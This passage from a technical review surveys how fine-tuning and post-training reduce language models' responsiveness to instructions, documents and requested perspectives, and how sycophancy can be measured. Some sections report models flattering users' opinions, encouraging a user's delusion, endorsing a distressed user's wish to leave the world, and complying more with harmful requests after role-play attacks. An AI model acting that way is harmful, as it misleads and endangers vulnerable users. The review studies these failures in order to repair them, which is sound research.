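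Response length also varied less between tasks after fine-tuning. The median had ranged from 46 words on programming to 242 on mathematics, but now ranged only from 20 to 54. This is closer to direct evidence that the model had become insensitive to its input than the fall in IFEval score is, although medians do not show how much length still varied between individual requests.

The pass rate fell by 11 points for length constraints and by at least 55 points for constraints on structure or specific content. Very short replies automatically satisfy any maximum length, which may explain part of this gap. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports similar shortening in Qwen3-4B, whose average IFEval response fell from 1,721 characters to 572 after fine-tuning on one task.

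Shi and colleagues' remedy is to have the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before training, then penalise the new model for departing from it on those answers. The quantity to minimise is

L_facts + λ · E[ KL( p₀(·|h) ‖ p(·|h) ) ]

Here L_facts is the ordinary loss on the new answers, p₀ and p are the next-token distributions of the original and new models, h is a prompt plus the answer so far, and λ is 0.25. The penalty's effect depends heavily on the text it is applied to.

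| Text on which the penalty applies | Average change in IFEval (points) |
|---|---|
| No penalty | −44.9 |
| Answers about the new facts | −43.3 |
| Text the original model generated without a prompt | −14.2 |
| The original model's answers to general instructions | about −3 |

A KL penalty on answers about the new facts did little to preserve instruction following, although it reduced the drop in mathematics scores from 28.0 points to 12.7. Across the five benchmarks, it reduced the average drop from 28.1 points to 20.6. Applying the penalty to general instructions instead reduced the average drop to 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts about as well as with standard fine-tuning.

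Changing the training answers helps less. In *RAFT*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) brought the answers closer to the model's natural style and also trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on text it had generated. Across three models and five subjects, this improved IFEval scores by 10.2% relative to standard fine-tuning, but reversed only part of the drop caused by fine-tuning.

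### Instruction following after reasoning training

Reasoning training teaches a model to write long chains of steps before it answers. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested its effect on instruction following with 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school exercises to competition questions. Each problem came with one, two or three checkable constraints, such as answering in Chinese or using no commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models met every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

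Fu and colleagues also trained their own models, using worked solutions from a stronger model, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, or both. These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

| Training | Obeyed every constraint | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
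| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, this model obeyed every constraint on 33 problems, down from 67. Fu and colleagues describe a consistent decline across four models, but the evidence is weaker for the others. For example, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 went from 42 problems to 33, which could easily be chance.

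The loss may come partly from the distance between the instruction and the answer. When Fu and colleagues repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, the share of problems on which Qwen3-32B met every constraint rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, although its mathematics accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could therefore meet many of the constraints it had been failing to meet.

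Reasoning training can leave instruction following mostly intact while making a model more likely to ignore other parts of its context. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025), reinforcement learning lowered an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model's IFEval score only from 62.4 to 59.8 and improved its use of software tools, but the model hallucinated tools much more often, for example by calling one that did not exist. The list of available tools is part of the context, so a model that invents one is ignoring information that IFEval does not test.

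The decline is also reversible. In *Rufus-Air*, an instruction-following stage after reasoning training raised the score on a set of difficult science questions by 3.2 points and lowered the score on a mathematics competition by only 1.2 points.

### Documents that contradict the model's knowledge

If a document names Paris as the capital of France, a correct answer does not show whether the model used the document. *Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests models on passages that contradict what they learned in pre-training. In one passage, an earthquake in 2030 destroys much of Kabul and the Afghan government moves the capital to Herat. A model that answers Herat is relying on the context, while one that answers Kabul is relying on its parametric knowledge, the facts stored in its weights.

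They built one set of 400 questions about invented world events and another from the biographies of 500 real people, with names and achievements swapped. In a third test, they told the model to change the endings of familiar quotations, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of the usual "fonder". This test measures whether the model follows an instruction, so the results apply to more than the use of supplied documents.

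Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B on general instruction datasets (TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca) and tested them every 50 steps. Reliance on the context rose and then fell. For Llama 2 on TULU, it rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the invented world events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before it declined. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the training data.

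Scores on four standard benchmarks kept rising long after reliance on the context had begun to fall. One of them, SQuAD, tests reading comprehension, but its passages generally agree with the facts a model already knows. A model can therefore do well by combining reading and recall, and its score may not show a shift from one to the other. Telling the model to answer only from the context did not prevent the decline in reliance on it.

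A comparison of finished models could miss this pattern, since Llama 2 ended slightly above where it began. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) finds that base models generally follow contradictory context at least as often as their instruction-tuned versions. The difference depends on how the context expresses the claim. The smallest Llama 3 base model followed the context much more than its tuned version when the wording varied in certainty, but much less when it varied in the kind of evidence cited.

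### Why reliance on the context falls

Goyal and colleagues tested several explanations by changing the training data for Llama 2.

| Training data | Did reliance on the context fall after its early rise? |
|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | Yes |
| Alpaca without examples that name countries or capitals | Yes, on questions about capitals |
| Only the Alpaca examples that include a context | Yes |
| Alpaca without the 25% of examples easiest to answer without the context | Barely |
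| All of SQuAD | Yes |
| SQuAD without the 25% of examples easiest to answer without the passage | No |

The second row shows that the model was not simply memorising facts that contradicted the test. The third and fifth rows show that adding a document to every example is not enough if the model can answer without it. For example, a passage about Lionel Messi's career adds little to a question about which country he plays for, because the model can probably answer that without the passage.

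Examples whose answers are already stored in the model's weights do little harm at first because their loss is already low. The loss for a single-token answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives it. Suppose p is 5% when only the context supplies the answer and 60% when the answer is already stored in the weights. The losses are 3.0 and 0.5 nats, so the examples that need the context dominate the updates. Once the model has learned to use the context, the probabilities might be 95% and 80%, with losses of 0.05 and 0.22 nats. The examples with stored answers then have more influence, and the model can reduce their loss further by relying on what is stored in its weights.

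Goyal and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs in a simplified transformer with one layer and one attention head (the component that decides how much weight each earlier token gets). Under their assumptions, the first training update moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back towards the subject of the question. Average attention to the context also rose and then fell in Llama 2, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in its answers.

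A natural remedy is to add training examples with false contexts, as *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) does for models that answer from retrieved documents. When Goyal and colleagues enlarged Alpaca by 10% with such examples, reliance on the context improved for the altered biographies but not for the quotations, and accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%. Whether a model should follow a document over what it learned in training also depends on the task, so maximum reliance on the context is not always the right goal.

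### Chat templates and the user's text

A model can also fail to use supplied text that doesn't contradict what it learned in training. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, hid a sentence in a long, irrelevant passage and asked the model to retrieve it. They ran 400 such tests on each of eight open models, in both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions, and measured the share of the sentence's key words that appeared in the answer.

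Most of the tuned models did worse than their pre-trained versions when the prompt used a chat template, the set of markers that separates the user's turn from the assistant's. The largest drop in recall was from 100% to 84.7%. Without the template, the same tuned model's recall was 99.3%, so it could still find the sentence. One model's recall instead rose from 86.9% before instruction tuning to 95.6% afterwards, even with the template.

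Wang, Bai and colleagues attribute the losses to a bias between the user and assistant roles. When the template marked text as the user's, the models attended less to it and more to the assistant's text. To test this, the researchers adjusted selected attention heads in Llama 2 13B Chat, reducing attention to everything except the user's text. Recall rose from 92.1% to 93.8%, below the 95.8% reached without the template. Accuracy on questions that required arithmetic with facts from a passage fell from 46.2% to 45.8%. The researchers acknowledge that attention may not fully explain the bias.

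Their remedy marks the training examples in which the context matters. A program runs each example through a previously tuned model and measures the attention from the response to the user's text, using the attention head where it is highest. If the average is above 0.6, the program adds an indicator token to the instruction. Only 10% to 23% of the instructions in three common datasets passed this threshold. After training, a user can add the same token to a prompt when the answer should depend on the supplied text.

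The indicator token raised SQuAD accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. Sentence retrieval improved most for Llama 2 7B trained on the ShareGPT dataset, from 33.8% to 70.1%. But that model's score on MT-Bench, a general test of response quality, fell from 6.49 to 5.74 out of 10. MT-Bench scores also fell in two other combinations and rose in the remaining six. Wang, Bai and colleagues warn that the model may also associate the token with unrelated features of the marked examples, such as their style. Using the token would then bring out those features as well as increase attention to context.

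### Training with and without documents

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two versions of each of three models on a dataset of 29,000 examples, one version with relevant documents and the other without. They then tested both versions with documents and measured their accuracy on 11 question-answering datasets.

| Model | Trained without documents | Trained with documents |
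|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 |

The gains were larger, between 11.6 and 21.0 points, on a dataset whose documents contradicted common knowledge. The version of Llama 3.1 trained with documents attended most to the document for 60.6% of the tokens it generated, compared with 23.6% for the other version. Lee and colleagues also compared each version's internal representations with and without a document. Adding the document changed these representations much more in the version trained with documents, where the average similarity was 0.55, than in the other version, where it was 0.83.

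These results are compatible with the decline that Goyal and colleagues found even when every example had a context. Lee and colleagues compared finished models, so a model trained with documents could have relied on them less at the end of training than at an earlier checkpoint and still beaten one trained without them.

The versions trained with documents did worse when the test supplied no document. Training on an equal mixture of examples with and without documents gave the best balance in a single model. Using two models, one for questions that came with a document and one for those that didn't, did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6 for the mixture.

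### The trade-off with faithfulness to documents

Training a model to use documents can also weaken its instruction following, and the reverse can happen too. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found both effects in early open models in *Dancing in Chains*. Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B to follow instructions made its answers less faithful to the supplied text. Further training the instruction-tuned Vicuna-7B on tasks that required such faithfulness made it worse at following instructions. Mixing the two kinds of training data reduced the conflict but did not remove it. Sampling several responses and training further on selected ones worked much better than mixing.

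*Context-DPO* (2024) provides some evidence against a fixed trade-off. It describes preference training that favours answers faithful to the context, even when the context contradicts the model's knowledge. The trained models were better at following prompts that changed a fact and asked a question that depended on it, and their accuracy on factual questions without a context changed by no more than 1% on average. But following a changed fact is more like using a document than obeying a format instruction, so this test does not show whether the training affected how well the models follow instructions about length or format.

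## When a stance or persona becomes fixed

An instruction can specify a viewpoint or a manner as well as a word limit. Suppose a careers assistant recommends the secure job whenever users are choosing between security and ambition. If a user says that ambition matters more to them, an assistant with only a strong default will argue for the riskier job, while one with a fixed stance will still recommend the secure one.

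In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured default collapse and steerability separately. Default collapse means that a model almost always expresses one perspective when the prompt specifies none. Steerability is the model's ability to adopt a perspective, role or style when told to. Persona lock-in is a fault in which a character or manner persists despite instructions or situations that call for another.

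A test whose prompt names no perspective can't distinguish a strong default from lock-in, because a steerable model and a locked-in one may both give the same answer every time.

### Training towards one side

Dierking and colleagues used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures, such as individualism versus collectivism, and the two actions express opposite poles of a dimension. For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each pole, for twelve runs per set-up. They kept 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

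They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1, always with multiple-choice questions. At each checkpoint they measured three things:

- Default: how often the model prefers the trained pole when the prompt names no perspective.
- Steering: how often it picks the matching option when the prompt describes one pole as a principle that it must follow without exception.
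- Recognition: how often it picks the matching option when the prompt states a principle and asks only which option fits it better.

A question counts towards steering or recognition only if the model answers correctly for both poles, so a model that always picks the same option scores zero.

The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning. The last column describes a later repair. A language model rated the free-form answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. A 7 is entirely on the side of the trained pole for default answers, or the requested pole for steered answers.

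| Measure | Before training | After training towards one pole | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steering | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The defaults start at the midpoint only because the figures are averages over runs trained towards opposite poles. Steering had already fallen to 27% after 48 updates, and it fell as far on questions about work and family as on topics the training had covered. So the models had learned something more general than answers to particular questions.

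The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. After 1,314 updates, steering on the multiple-choice questions had fallen to 0.7%. When the same models were told to argue for the pole opposed to their training, their free-form answers averaged 4.89, still on the requested side of the midpoint. They could often argue for a view that they would not select as a multiple-choice option, so the multiple-choice figures make the loss look larger than it was.

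The test compares the probabilities of the letters A and B, but Llama's training used the full text of the options. In three of the twelve final runs, the probability of either letter had fallen close to zero, which makes the comparison unreliable. This problem doesn't explain the collapse, because steering was at most 0.9% even in the six runs that still gave the two letters at least 80% of the probability.

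### How hard the training pushes

The DPO runs show that a model can have a near-total default without being locked in. The default became nearly total at every strength of the KL penalty, which holds a model close to its starting point. But steering stayed above 80% with a penalty weight of 2 and fell below 25% with a weight of 0.05. Checking only the default would have shown little difference between these models.

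The RLHF results were less consistent. As the penalty weight fell from 0.2 to 0.001, the final default rose from 52% to 92%, and steering on multiple-choice questions declined faster. Free-form answers showed roughly the reverse order, with final steering scores of 4.31 at a weight of 0.1 and 5.38 at 0.001. Longer training reduced free-form steering at every setting, so the evidence against long one-sided training is stronger than the evidence against a weak penalty.

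Disagreement in the training data gave limited protection. With a quarter of the preference labels favouring the opposing pole, the default still reached 93% under the weakest penalty, about the same as with unanimous labels. The reward model had scored the majority's preferred pole higher on nearly every question, and optimisation amplifies even small reward gaps. With 45% of the labels opposed, the default reached 70%.

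### "Can't" or "won't"

A model may fail to adopt a requested perspective because it can't identify the option that fits, or because it identifies that option but doesn't choose it. The recognition test is meant to separate these explanations. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, recognition and steering declined together, and recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. On a smaller set of questions, the models identified the right option for each pole but still didn't follow the instruction.

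A recognition score of 11% is weak evidence that the models can't tell which option fits a principle. Random guesses would be right for both poles a quarter of the time, so a lower score suggests that the models tended to pick the same option whichever principle they saw. They may have learned to choose the trained pole on any question in this format, even one that asked only about fit. They could also argue for the opposing pole in free-form answers, which supports this reading.

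Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models on recognition questions alone. Each question appeared with both principles, and the right option depended on the principle, so a model that ignored it could be right only half the time. After a small number of updates, recognition and steering had both risen above 90%, although the training contained no steering prompts. The default stayed at 92% or more in ten of the twelve runs, but fell to 74% in one and to 35% in another, which the earlier training had pushed towards short-term orientation.

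The repair fits what Goyal and colleagues found with documents, where models relied on the context for longer when the training examples were hard to answer without it. But it doesn't prove that lost recognition caused the loss of steering. The two prompts have similar wording and the same layout, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from transfer between closely related tasks. Free-form steering recovered too, which is harder to explain by layout alone, but only 87% of the repaired models' free-form answers were valid, and only 21% in one run. The configurations were run once each, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between repetitions.

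A smaller experiment gives another reason for doubt, using 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagreed. Before training, the model passed the recognition test on 13% of held-out questions and the steering test on 46%, so it often followed a perspective on questions where it failed to recognise the matching answers. Training towards one group lowered steering to 31% but raised recognition to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the decline in steering. Recognition training again repaired the model, raising recognition to 64% and steering to 66%, with the default at 90%.

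### Steerability in released models

Dierking and colleagues deliberately pushed one value in one direction. Commercial post-training combines many aims, so their results show that one-sided pressure can cause lock-in, but not how common lock-in is. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of three released models, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. They used tasks where the model had to adapt to examples in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from their previous ones.

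With examples in the prompt, instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, also given with examples, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2, so it did not cause a general decline in learning from examples.

Measuring only accuracy would understate the change. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, instruction tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4% but raised its average loss from 1.50 to 4.10 nats. The typical (geometric mean) probability it gave to a person's real answer therefore dropped from about 22% to under 2%. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may create strong expectations that examples don't easily override, but they leave the cause open.

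To remedy this, they fine-tune the pre-trained model on sequences of examples from the same person or source, so that each example helps to predict the next. On multiple-choice tasks from new sources, the fine-tuned model's accuracy matched the pre-trained model's in 10 of 15 comparisons, beat it in 3 and fell short in 2. In these tests, a model has to infer a perspective from examples, so a model that fails them might still follow an explicit description of the same perspective.

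### Choosing the mix of perspectives

A developer who wants a less one-sided default could set a target for how often each perspective should appear. Dierking and colleagues add a penalty to the RLHF objective for departing from such a target. At the optimum, the mix of perspectives is a weighted geometric average of the target and the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose ordinary RLHF favours one perspective by 99 to 1, the target is an even split, and the new penalty has the same weight as the KL penalty. The odds then fall to the square root of 99, or about 10 to 1, and the minority perspective appears in 9% of responses instead of 1%.

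In two preliminary runs, the mix on one dimension moved closer to its target, but the reward pushed another dimension towards one end. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether this preserved steerability. An even split may do little for users, since a model can produce one by choosing at random, regardless of who is asking.

### The same approach to every problem

The difference between variety and responsiveness matters especially in personal advice, where one person may need comfort and another a challenge. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into five advisory personas. A Healer supports people and a Stoic challenges them, and both help them see their situation clearly and make their own decision. An Enabler comforts people and a Doomer confronts them, but neither gives that help. A Technician offers neutral, practical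 guidance.

Kumar and colleagues took 1,280 situations from Reddit, in 14 contexts that ranged from domestic violence to personal finance. They compared the top-rated human reply to each with advice from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models of late 2025. The models did not see which forum a post came from. The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, labelled between 91.3% and 99.8% of the models' replies as Healer, compared with 46.2% of the human ones. Two other judges labelled the same replies, and the table shows the share that each labelled as Healer.

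| Source of replies | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 55.4% | 65.4% |

Labels from all three judges showed a large gap between people and models, but only GPT-5.4-nano's showed near-total uniformity in all three models. Those labels are far from certain. On a sample that one researcher labelled by hand, GPT-5.4-nano's scores matched the researcher's 73% of the time for comfort or challenge, but only 47% of the time for agency and realism. The Healer category also includes neutral replies that engage with the person's choices, as well as reassurance.

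People changed their approach with the context. The main judge classified 26% of their replies about domestic violence as something other than Healer, compared with 93% of their replies to posters whom other users had found to be in the wrong. Gemini 3 Pro varied most among the models, but its share of non-Healer replies ranged only from 0% to 26%.

To summarise the variety, Kumar and colleagues use the effective number of personas:

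N_eff = exp( −Σ_c p(c) log p(c) )

Here p(c) is the share of replies with persona c. The result is 5 if all five personas are equally common and 1 if only one appears. Human replies scored 3.87, and the three models scored between 1.01 and 1.45.

The exponent is the entropy H(Z) from the first section, where Z is the persona. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so a low score limits how much the persona can depend on the situation. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 1.45 means its choice of persona carried at most 0.37 nats (log 1.45) of information about the situation. A high score may reflect only random variation, as in template collapse.

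On 1,652 situations from a larger collection, the share of Healer replies from Olmo 3 7B rose from 26.9% in the base model to 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 78.2% after DPO, then fell to 74.0% in the final checkpoint. The shift towards Healer replies was consistent across the three judges, but the change in the effective number of personas was not. It fell from 3.73 to 2.33 under GPT-5.4-nano and rose under the other two.

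Kumar and colleagues also measured how often the model's persona matched that of the human reply to the same post. Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.07 for the base model and 0.08 for the final one. The base model's personas varied more, but they matched people's choices no better. Post-training changed the default persona, but this measure shows no loss of responsiveness, because the base model's agreement was already close to chance. The base model also needed a different prompt format, which makes the comparison less exact.

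### Variety without a good match

An obvious fix is to train the model on human advice. Kumar and colleagues trained three versions of Olmo 3 this way: one on the human reply alone, one on a short plan followed by the reply, and one on a reconstructed rationale followed by the reply. The effective number of personas rose from 2.33 to between 4.08 and 4.40, compared with 4.08 for the human replies.

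The imitators' personas became as varied as the humans', but their agreement with the human persona rose much less, to a κ of about 0.21. A model that chose personas at random in human proportions would match the human reply's persona 28% of the time. With the same proportions, a κ of 0.21 corresponds to matching it 43% of the time.

The imitators' mistakes were often harmful. When the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the imitators' replies were Doomer replies. When the human reply was supportive, 27% to 31% were Enabler replies, up from 12.5% for the original model.

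In a blinded study, 178 people with experience of giving advice compared these replies with the original model's. They ranked each imitator above the original only about a quarter of the time, both for what the advice seeker would want now and for what would help in the longer term. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that imitation would improve the ratings. On seven-point scales, raters scored the imitators about 1.5 points lower on truth and accountability and more than 1 point higher on perceived harm. The study doesn't show how much of this was due to the approach and how much to wording or tone, which the models had also copied. The top-rated comment on Reddit also isn't always good advice, since voters can reward cruelty or confidence.

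### Teaching the approach before the delivery

The original model could challenge posters constructively but rarely did, which makes this partly a "won't" failure by the earlier distinction. When the human reply had challenged the poster, at least one of the model's six attempts was Stoic in 7.9% of cases. Guidance derived from the human reply raised that share to between 21.7% and 23.1%.

Measurements inside the model are consistent with this. Kumar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state just before it replied, to predict whether the human reply was support, challenge or practical help. The classifier averaged 65.4% accuracy across the three categories, while the model's replies averaged 30.8%. For challenge, the classifier reached 75% and the replies 5%. However, a classifier given only the model's initial representations of the words reached 59.9%, so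 much of the signal is in the wording of the post. There is also no evidence that the model uses this signal.

The most successful repair had two stages:

1. The model wrote three ordinary replies to each situation and three guided by a rationale reconstructed from the human reply. Supervised fine-tuning then used the reply whose approach was closest to the human one, so the model learned the approach in its own words.
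2. Reinforcement learning rewarded the quality of new replies, as rated by a judge that did not see the human reply.

After training, the model needed only the situation as input. The table gives averages from the Gemma and Qwen judges. Persona fit is the share of replies that match the constructive version of the human approach, so if the reference is Doomer, a Stoic reply counts as a match. The final column applies the earlier single-feature formula, assuming that situations that warrant pushback are as common as those that don't.

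| Model | Persona fit | Pushback when warranted | Pushback when unwarranted | Dependence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% | 0.04 |
| Imitation of human replies alone | 12.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.15 |
| First stage only | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% | 0.14 |
| Second stage only | 31.4% | 28.6% | 2.8% | 0.10 |
| Both stages | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% | 0.19 |

Imitation made pushback depend more on the situation, so its variety was not entirely random, but its poor persona fit shows that the pushback often took the wrong form. The two-stage model challenged people almost as often as the imitation model when they needed it, and about half as often when they didn't. Training on model-written replies also kept IFEval scores within 3 percentage points of the original model's, whereas training on the human replies alone lowered them by 23 points.

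Human raters judged the two-stage model less favorably than the model judges did. In a second study, 159 people ranked it above the original 56.3% of the time for longer-term help and 49.5% of the time for immediate preference. The model judges rated it 0.36 points less harmful than the original on the seven-point scale, but people rated it 0.21 points more harmful. People also rated it only 0.15 points higher for truth and accountability, compared with 0.98 from the model judges, one of which had supplied the training reward. The repair is promising as a way to vary the approach, but people's harm ratings are a reason for caution, and neither study followed anyone who acted on the advice.

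### The case for a stable character

A model that changes too readily is also dangerous. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training gives models a helpful assistant character but ties them to it only loosely. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and recorded their activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its response. They then subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average when the models responded in their usual manner, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A response's position along this axis indicates how close the model is to its usual character.

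The models stayed close to that character in simulated conversations about coding and writing. They drifted from it when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. In one of these conversations, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were discovering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

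A model that drifts is still responding to its context. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, so the models responded strongly, but in a way that harmed the user.

Lu and colleagues also asked models harmful questions after having them play a role. The further the role was from the assistant character, the more often the models complied, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The demon role led to more harmful answers than the angel role, although both were about equally far from the assistant character, so distance does not fully explain compliance.

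To limit drift, Lu and colleagues adjust the activations while the model is running:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at position 8 stays there and one at position 2 moves up to 5. The other components of the activation do not change. In Qwen and Llama, this adjustment reduced harmful responses to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

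The models still varied their manner under the limit. In the case studies, they gave emotional support but also encouraged users to seek other people's company. Qwen accepted the role of a broker who dealt in inside information, then refused the unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. But these are individual conversations, and the benchmarks don't measure steerability. Requests to write in a particular literary voice also moved models away from the assistant character, so a limit on drift could weaken some legitimate roles. The experiments used simulated users and open models that were not at the frontier.

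Kumar and colleagues accept the need for a stable character but object to a fixed approach. These positions are compatible if developers specify which features should stay constant and which should vary. Suppose one user writes that their shop closed last month and they can't stop crying, while another is about to remortgage their home to keep a failing shop open. The model should show both users the same honesty and concern, but the first probably needs comfort, and the second needs someone to question the plan. A model that reassured them both would keep its manner constant, but it would fail to show the second user the honesty and concern that its manner was supposed to express.

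## How sycophancy differs from ignoring the context

If a model reassures every user, its tone does not depend on the context. A sycophantic model can look similar in a single conversation, but its answers depend heavily on one part of the context, the user's opinion.

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chat and asks whether it allows dogs. A sycophantic model answers yes if the tenant adds "I'm fairly sure it does" and no if the tenant adds "I'm fairly sure it doesn't". The lease has little effect on the answer, but a measure of total input dependence can still give a normal score because the answer changes with the tenant's stated belief.

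The fault is easier to see if a developer records whether each answer agrees with the user instead of whether it is yes or no. Some tenants are right about their lease and others are wrong, so agreement should vary with the lease. A sycophantic model almost always agrees, regardless of the lease. Its yes-or-no answers change whenever the user's opinion does because it follows a fixed rule of agreeing with the user.

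A model can use a flattering tone and still respond to its context. For example, it might praise every tenant for reading the lease carefully, then correctly tell half of them that they have misread it.

### Varying the evidence and the opinion

To separate these cases, a developer can vary the lease and the tenant's opinion independently, which gives four prompts. Let p(e, u) be the share of "yes" answers, where e is 1 if the lease allows dogs and 0 if it forbids them, and u is 1 if the tenant thinks it allows them and 0 if not. Then

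evidence effect = ½ [ p(1,1) − p(0,1) + p(1,0) − p(0,0) ]

opinion effect = ½ [ p(1,1) − p(1,0) + p(0,1) − p(0,0) ]

The evidence effect is the average rise in "yes" answers when only the lease changes, and the opinion effect is the average rise when only the opinion changes. The lease settles this question, so a good model's evidence effect is close to 100 percentage points and its opinion effect is close to zero.

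The table gives invented rates for four models. The last model needs two rows because its tone and its answers behave differently.

| Model | Lease yes, tenant yes | Lease yes, tenant no | Lease no, tenant yes | Lease no, tenant no | Evidence effect | Opinion effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90 | 0 |
| Follows the opinion | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% | 0 | 90 |
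| Fixed stance | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Agreeable tone: "yes" answers | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 90 | 0 |
| Agreeable tone: praise for the tenant | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0 |

If the four prompts are equally likely, the model that follows the evidence and the model that follows the opinion both give answers that carry 0.71 bits of information about the prompt. The total therefore doesn't distinguish them. Splitting it into information about the lease and information about the tenant's opinion does, because all 0.71 bits concern the lease for the first model and the opinion for the second.

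A test that uses only mistaken users can make a fixed-stance model look like one that follows the evidence. If every lease in the test allows dogs and every tenant thinks otherwise, the fixed-stance model is right 95% of the time. Overall agreement rates don't distinguish the two models either, because both agree with the tenant in half of all cases.

Real models usually respond to both the evidence and the user's opinion. For example, rates of 95%, 60%, 50% and 5% across the four prompts would give an evidence effect of 50 points and an opinion effect of 40. The opinion effect can also be near zero because the model gives in to some users and contradicts others for no good reason, and these changes cancel out. Developers should therefore also record how often the answer changes in either direction when the opinion changes.

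When only two answers are possible, a single "yes" could come from the lease or from a fixed stance. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this ambiguity by making the model's usual answer, the user's answer and the document's answer all different, so each reply shows which source the model followed. For example, a model might assume a notice period of one month, while the tenant claims two and the lease requires three.

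*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as either yielding to user pressure or ignoring the evidence, so a model that ignored the evidence would be sycophantic even if no user could sway it. Separate names are more useful because the remedies differ. A fixed-stance model needs to respond more to its context, while a model that follows the user's opinion needs to respond less to that part of it.

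### Results from a two-by-two test

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, ran a test of this kind on 36 scenarios from 12 fields, such as healthcare and finance. They added relevant evidence, pressure from an interested person, both or neither. The evidence and pressure always favoured the same conclusion, so the test measured the effect of adding each one, but not how the model responds when they conflict. For ordered answers, the effect is the chance that adding evidence or pressure moves the answer towards that conclusion, minus the chance that it moves the answer away.

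When Qwen3-8B had to oppose a claim, support it or say it was uncertain, evidence had an effect of 0.35 and pressure had an effect of 0.12. When it had to recommend for or against an action, evidence had an effect of −0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero, and pressure had an effect of 0.18. The same model could therefore look responsive to evidence when judging claims but sycophantic when giving advice.

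Evidence for a proposal made the model's recommendations more favourable on average, but so did evidence against it. The second shift went against the evidence and cancelled out the first, so the average effect on advice was near zero. A developer should therefore report results separately for evidence for and against a proposal.

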